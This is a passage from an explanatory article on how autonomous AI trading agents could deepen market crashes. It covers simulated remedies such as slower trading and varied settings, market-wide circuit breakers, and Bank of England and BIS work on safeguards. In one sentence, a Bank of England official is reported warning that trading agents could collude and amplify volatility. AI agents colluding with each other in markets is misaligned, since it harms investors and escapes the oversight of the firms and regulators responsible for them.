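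The best remedy also depended on the kind of risk rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the extreme fall by 65%, while slower trading reduced it by 19%. When every agent sold after losses, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

Giving agents different loss limits may not help. Suppose 100 agents each push the price down by 0.1 when they sell. If they all sell after a fall of 10, an initial fall of 9 stays at 9, but one of 12 grows to 22. If their limits are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the fall of 12 still grows to 22, and the fall of 9 grows to 18 because each small decline triggers a few more sales. Spreading the limits removes the sudden drop at 10 but makes moderate falls worse. Slower selling works differently because it gives some buyers time to arrive between sales.

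To see what such agents might do in a real crisis, Kohli replayed past price data with agents holding 10% of the market. They deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, and the combined measures reduced that to 2.5 points. In the 2008 crisis, which developed more slowly, the agents made the market's lowest point slightly less severe, because they sold early and had begun buying again before then.

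These figures depend on assumptions nobody can check yet. The model has no traders who anticipate the agents' sales, and such traders could steady prices by buying or make things worse by selling before the agents do. It covers only large American companies, and Kohli chose the agents' market share as a scenario. The comparison between measures is more reliable than the exact sizes of their effects. The combination reduced extreme selling by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions Kohli tried.

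Some of these measures suit an individual agent as well as the market. Spreading trades over five days improved clients' results by the equivalent of about 0.4 percentage points a year, after allowing for risk, because slower trades moved prices less. Varying the settings had no measurable effect on clients, so a wealth manager would gain little by doing it alone. A cap on agents' total trading needs information from many companies. Kohli proposes that the companies add up their trades in encrypted form, with random noise to protect clients' privacy. With ten million clients, the noise made no difference to the cap. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the cap by mistake on many ordinary days.

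### Stopping the whole market

A trading halt removes the disadvantage of waiting, because faster agents can't act while others check the facts. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the fall comes near the end of the day. If it falls 20%, they close until the next day. In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991), Greenwald and Stein argue that buyers may stay away from a crash because they don't know what price they will pay. A halt gives them time to see how much others want to sell.

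An approaching halt can also cause selling. Subrahmanyam showed in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that traders may bring their orders forward because they fear being unable to trade later. Buyers may similarly rush to switch suppliers before capacity runs out. In January 2016, China introduced trading halts that took effect when the market fell 5% and 7%. On 7 January, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that day. The limits were close together, so traders had good reason to sell quickly when trading resumed after the first halt. But prices were already falling for other reasons, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the selling the halts caused.

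A market-wide halt also prevents anyone from trading at an absurd price, whereas trading continues when many agents pause separately. An agent that normally offers to buy and sell might therefore do less harm by trading smaller amounts, with a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, than by switching itself off. The recovery after the five-second pause in 2010 suggests that even a very short halt can help, although the market might have recovered without one.

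The Bank of England is considering similar protections for AI. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech on 30 June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents reacting the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. She raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also asked whether developers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives. Breeden presented these as questions for research, not planned rules, and said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

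In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, examined how AI trading models might threaten financial stability. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

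These warnings concern what agents could do, and few agents yet trade freely. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Committee assessed the use of such agents in the most important financial functions as limited. In an October survey of British financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These groups overlap because one firm can use several kinds of agent. The Committee wants safeguards to increase as firms give their agents more power.

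In *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), the Bank of England is also working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated market for testing such safeguards. Its portfolio managers are language-model agents. The researchers plan to compare these agents with simple rule-based traders, find out what makes the agents act alike, and test interventions. This could show whether Kohli's results still hold when the agents are language models.

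According to Business Quarter, the Committee also wants firms to be able to establish which system started a transaction, on whose behalf and with what authority, because it is concerned about who pays when something goes wrong. Such records could also help agents interpret a sudden fall if exchanges used them to publish how much of the selling came from automatic risk rules. In Gennotte and Leland's calculations, that kind of knowledge reduced a fall of 30% to 1%.
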